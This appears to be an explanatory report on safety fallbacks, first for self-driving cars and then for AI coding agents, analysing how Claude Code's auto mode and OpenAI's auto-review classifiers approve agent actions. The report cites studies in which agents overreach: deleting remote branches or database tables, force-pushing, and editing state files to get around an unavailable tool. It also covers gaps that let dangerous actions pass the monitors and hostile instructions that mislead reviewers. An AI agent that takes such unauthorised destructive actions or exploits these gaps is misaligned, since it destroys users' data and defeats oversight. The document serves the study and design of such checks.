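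Always staying put would also be dangerous. If a car stays in its lane after a light scrape on a fast road, another driver could hit it, which is why designers have cars pull over. Cruise's software update would have kept the car still in this crash, but the company gave no estimate of how often the update would leave cars in traffic unnecessarily. A longer pause after the first stop might have reduced both risks by giving a remote assistant time to look at the camera images.

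### Hundreds of cars waiting for help

A fallback that is safe for one car can fail when many cars use it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

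The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted more than 1,500 stalls by Waymo cars at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. A company spokesperson told The Voice, a local news site, that just over 800 cars entered the affected area. Some cars must therefore have stalled more than once. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area.

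Such a backlog can grow quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 800 cars each request help once every four hours on an ordinary day. That makes about three requests a minute, and five workers who take 30 s per request can answer ten a minute. If a power cut makes each moving car request help every 20 minutes, 40 requests a minute arrive at first. The queue grows until 600 cars are waiting. The 200 still moving then send ten requests a minute, which the workers can handle. At that rate, each waiting car blocks the road for an hour before a worker answers its request.

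Stopping to ask for help is cautious for a single car, but the design assumes that help will arrive soon, and therefore that most other cars don't need it at the same time. The power cut made that assumption false for the whole fleet. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the cut also knocked out mobile networks. An earthquake or a fire could do the same when emergency vehicles most need clear roads.

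Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The cars also blocked one another. According to an analysis by Stanford CIS, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It responded to the power cut by giving the cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check that might occasionally have caught a real danger. A fleet-wide limit on the number of cars sent into a blacked-out area would shorten the queue and keep the human check, though it would leave some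 passengers without a ride.

### Stating the assumptions in advance

In 2022 the engineers' association IEEE published a standard, IEEE 2846, on the assumptions that automated vehicles make about other road users. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models, such as how fast a pedestrian may move or how hard the car ahead may brake. The standard leaves the numbers for developers or regulators to choose.

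Choosing a maximum speed for pedestrians involves the same trade-off as limiting an intruder's acceleration in the ACAS X proofs. A car at 45 mph with the braking limits of Uber's SUV has to start braking 42 m before a pedestrian's crossing point. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 2.1 s. If the assumed maximum is 1.5 m/s, the car must brake for anyone within about 3 m of its lane who might cross. If the maximum is 3 m/s, to allow for running, the distance is more than 6 m, and on many streets the car would have to slow down for people walking along the pavement.

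Writing down the assumptions would have exposed the weakness in Uber's software, because few reviewers would accept that an unidentified object in the road always stays still. But an assumed limit on pedestrians' speed protects only people the software treats as pedestrians. To protect the woman in Tempe, Uber would have had to apply that limit to every object that might be a person, which would have caused more false alarms.

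The standard also concerns other road users' behaviour, so it does not cover all the assumptions behind a fallback. Cruise's car relied on a correct map and accurate detection of where it had been hit, while Waymo's cars relied on a prompt answer from a remote worker. Developers have to find and test such assumptions separately.

### How common such failures are

A crash investigation alone cannot show how often a failure happens. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise reviewed its driving data, ran simulations, and concluded that its collision software could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

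Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles. At the estimated rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is between 5% and 39%, so the crash is compatible with the estimate, though it fits the upper end better. The recall covered software on 950 cars. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have between one such collision every two years and about five a year.

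Investigators also depend heavily on the company's cooperation. Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied, did not have time to examine every relevant part of the software, and published its findings with many passages blacked out. An academic analysis by Koopman (2024) drew mainly on the same report. Cruise's early account to journalists left out the dragging, and its leaders did not correct it even after they knew about the dragging.

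Crash rates give a better overall picture. Waymo's cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries, according to company data reported in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). The cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver by December 2025. That is enough to measure fairly common crashes but too few to compare deaths reliably, since American roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

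A low crash rate can also hide a rare but preventable failure. A fault that injures someone once every 50 million miles would add about two injuries in 100 million miles, which might hardly change the comparison with human drivers. Crash statistics also leave out harm that involves no collision, such as the ambulance delay in San Francisco.

Average crash rates are least informative about unusual conditions. On 17 November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that California's motor vehicle department had issued the order after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters". *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in all five areas where it had been doing so. Roadworks make up so little of a fleet's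 mileage that its cars could handle them badly and still have a good overall crash rate.

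## What a deployed check on coding agents shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve most of these actions. But people who receive many harmless requests tend to stop reading them, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road. Users approved 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of the requests were probably safe, but users seem to have looked more carefully at the plans Claude Code showed them, since they rejected 39% of those. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

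In auto mode, a second AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, decides in the user's place whether to approve or block actions. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. By late November it was the default for terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. The classifier works from a record of the session with much of the context deliberately removed.

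### From a proposed action to a decision

1. **Allowlist.** Claude Code allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and applies the user's own rules. It suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
2. **Project edits.** It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because users can review them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions. A few sensitive files are excluded.
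3. **Quick filter.** Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the classifier. It first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. **Slower reasoning.** If the quick filter objects, the classifier reads the same record again and reasons before it decides.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

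In September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier decided whether the agent could delete a user's entire home folder. By late November, a fixed rule had replaced the classifier for such deletions. In a terminal, Claude Code now asks the user and refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes. The rule misses some commands, so Anthropic also recommends restricting file access through the operating system.

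### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and all of the agent's actions except simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the results of its actions from the classifier's input.

Anthropic removes the explanations because a persuasive one could lead the classifier to approve a bad action. It removes the results because files and web pages can contain hostile instructions. When it tried adding both back, the classifier got worse at detecting overreaching actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and less influenced by the agent's view of the task, but it published no figures for this comparison. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangers, but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

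The main drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a name came from. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier receives the job's identifier but not the search results, so it can't determine whether the identifier belongs to the user's job, belongs to a colleague's or was invented. Anthropic's policy is to block the deletion.

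A similar rule covers forced deletions of a folder whose name is stored in a variable. If the value came only from an earlier command's output, the classifier blocks the deletion because it can't determine what would be deleted. The agent can retry with the full path written out. The classifier can then check the path against its rules, but it still can't determine how the agent got that path.

### How agents have lost data

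Anthropic's log includes a case in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work on a project, from a remote server. In Anthropic's account, the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names and deleted them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent could not have learned by running a command which branches the user wanted deleted. Auto mode is meant to block such a deletion because the request is vague and the action irreversible.

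*SNARE* (2026), a study of overreaching coding agents, cites recent incidents in which agents deleted records or wiped databases in live systems. In its tests, about one in five harmless tasks led an agent to do something unauthorised. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran about 7,500 tests on 500 harmless tasks. Claude Code and two other products with permissive settings overreached in 5.4–27.7% of runs, depending on the underlying model. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, overreached in 0.2–4.5%. Both studies chose tasks likely to tempt an agent to overreach, so agents probably do so less often in ordinary work.

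### The March 2026 figures

Anthropic measured the quick filter alone and the complete classifier.

| Test set | Error | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets more of the dangerous actions through. A false alarm does little harm here, because the agent can usually find another way to continue.

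The miss rate is much less certain than the false-alarm rate. With about nine misses in 52 actions, the true rate could be from 9% to 30% (at 95% confidence). The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude any harm that nobody noticed. Only the company can measure false alarms on its real traffic, but its employees may give clearer instructions than its customers or work on different systems.

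In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Showing it more command output would not solve this, because the evidence about consent is in the user's messages.

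Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its later documentation sets a stricter standard, under which a user who wants to lift a block has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch to overwrite. The approval normally covers one action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* also warns that the classifier may no longer receive a user's limit, such as "don't push", after Claude Code shortens the conversation to save space. A fixed rule against the command avoids this problem.

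### Auto mode against human reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each tester worked on a coding task in a test environment and approved or rejected the agent's requests. The researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic's counts break down as follows.

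| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If these testers had reviewed everything auto mode allowed, they would have stopped only six more commands. They also became less careful over time. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's blocking rate stayed the same.

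This is strong evidence that routine approval by people is a weak safeguard. But the testers had none of their own work at stake, and an engineer changing a live database may read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The planted commands were also recognisable from their text, so the study doesn't show how auto mode handles a harmful command that looks harmless. There is also no matching false-alarm rate for the 89%, since the 0.4% was measured on other actions and an earlier version.

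Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall.

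Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well its agents resist hostile instructions in the content they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test could show little about how much protection auto mode added. The developer Simon Willison welcomed the result but asked for more independent confirmation (Willison (2026)).

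Reports from customers are harder to interpret. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms alone could explain that figure, because at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block. A Gusto engineer interviewed for the article turns off auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action himself.

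### Supplying facts without the agent's account

Anthropic improved the classifier by having its own software supply some of the missing context. For example, the command "git reset --hard" restores a project's files to their last saved version. This is harmless if nothing has changed since then, but otherwise it destroys unsaved work. The command's text is the same in both cases, so Claude Code now checks for unsaved work and passes the result to the classifier, which doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

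Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested such changes with synthetic attacks over two weeks. It shared one set of attacks with Anthropic and withheld another. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The secret set is the better test because Anthropic could not tune the classifier to it. On this set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. If the old version missed 12% of the set, the new one would miss about 8%, so the improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic had not studied. However, Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

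This approach requires designers to anticipate which facts will matter. Even if the agent looks up whether a repository is public, the output doesn't reach the classifier. The classifier treats the repository as private unless other evidence indicates that it is public. Users can describe their systems in advance, for instance by naming the databases that hold personal data, but the description helps only if it is complete and up to date.

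### OpenAI's reviewer receives more context

OpenAI made a different choice for Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer, a second Codex agent, typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant actions and their results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts without changing anything, though it rarely does. It could therefore find out where a job's identifier came from, but it is more exposed to misleading text.

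OpenAI relies more on a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks that the agent can reach. The reviewer assesses only actions that need to go beyond those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713. After four of the seven refusals, the agent finds a safer way, and after the other three, it stops to ask the user.

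In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer blocked 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. In Anthropic's March test, auto mode blocked about 83% of real overreaching actions, but the two sets of actions are too different to show which choice of context works better. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that it never assesses harm done inside the sandbox. An agent with permission to edit a project folder can therefore damage its files without review.

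### Independent tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on requests that made their purpose clear but not their exact target, extent or risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones.

One reason was the exemption for edits inside the project folder, which kept 93 of the 253 actions from reaching the classifier. When a command-line tool was unavailable, agents often edited the files that record a system's state instead, which had an equivalent effect. This gap was widest in clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 93% of the dangerous actions. The exemption works like the height below which TCAS II gives no instructions, except that an agent can enter the unmonitored zone by choosing a different tool.

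The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones among the 160 that reached it. It therefore blocked safe actions about as often as dangerous ones, which is no better than blocking 30% of all actions at random. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their workload, which used deliberately ambiguous requests. The test also predates the improvements that Anthropic announced in August.

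*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test from September, measured how many unnecessary actions a monitor would permit. It presented five defences, including auto mode, with calls that weren't needed for 97 harmless tasks, such as adjusting a rent payment. It weighted the calls by potential harm, so an irreversible payment counted 27 times as much as reading the wrong file. Auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total, while the other four allowed 8–13%. But auto mode refused only 1–3% of the calls the agent was entitled to make, compared with 5–40% for the others.

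The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Sharma and colleagues presented each call to auto mode without the actions that would normally precede it. They also could score only the calls that its agent made. They delivered the calls through the agent's background instructions. When they put the same instructions in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, which shows that its decisions depend heavily on what the user appears to have requested.

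### Commands whose effects are in another file

A command can be exactly what the user asked for and still destroy data. In one test from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the user asked the agent to update a database by running "make migrate". This command runs instructions from a separate file, which in this test included deleting three of the database's tables. Neither the request nor the command contained any sign of danger. Auto mode allowed the command, and the tables were lost.

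Wu and colleagues built 102 such tasks, each paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but harmless instructions. The dangerous tasks ended in harm 71.6% of the time without an approval check and 62.7% of the time with auto mode. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, and the classifier was an OpenAI model, so the rates may differ with Anthropic's models.

Their alternative, Caper, runs the command before deciding:

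1. It saves a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with network access disabled, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It gives an AI model a short report of the files that changed, any attempts to connect to a network and any passwords that the command read.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

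The command runs only once, so an approved result can't go out of date the way an ordinary preview can. In the database test, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and Caper blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the safe part of the update. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper, while keeping the same agent and approver model, cut the share of tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the share was 19.7% without any check, 14.8% with the classifier, and 10.0% with Caper.

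Wu and colleagues also varied the information that the approver received, outside Claude Code:

| Information | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command and conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects only | 1.0% | 0% |

Showing the approver predicted effects, which resemble a predictive guardrail's forecasts, prevented much of the harm but did not reduce false alarms, because the approver remained uncertain. Showing it observed effects reduced both harm and false alarms. Adding the conversation to the observed effects worsened the result, which fits Anthropic's finding that more context can make detection worse. But the request is the same in the dangerous and safe versions of each task, so this benchmark favours leaving the conversation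 out. In ordinary work, the request may be the only sign of whether the user wanted certain files deleted.

Caper took roughly three seconds per decision, about as long as the same approver without a report. But it can undo only changes inside the isolated environment, so it can't reverse an email the agent has sent or a deletion on a remote server. Wu and colleagues suggest intercepting requests to outside systems and returning placeholder answers while the command runs. This would show the approver the command's request to the remote database, but not how much data it would have destroyed.
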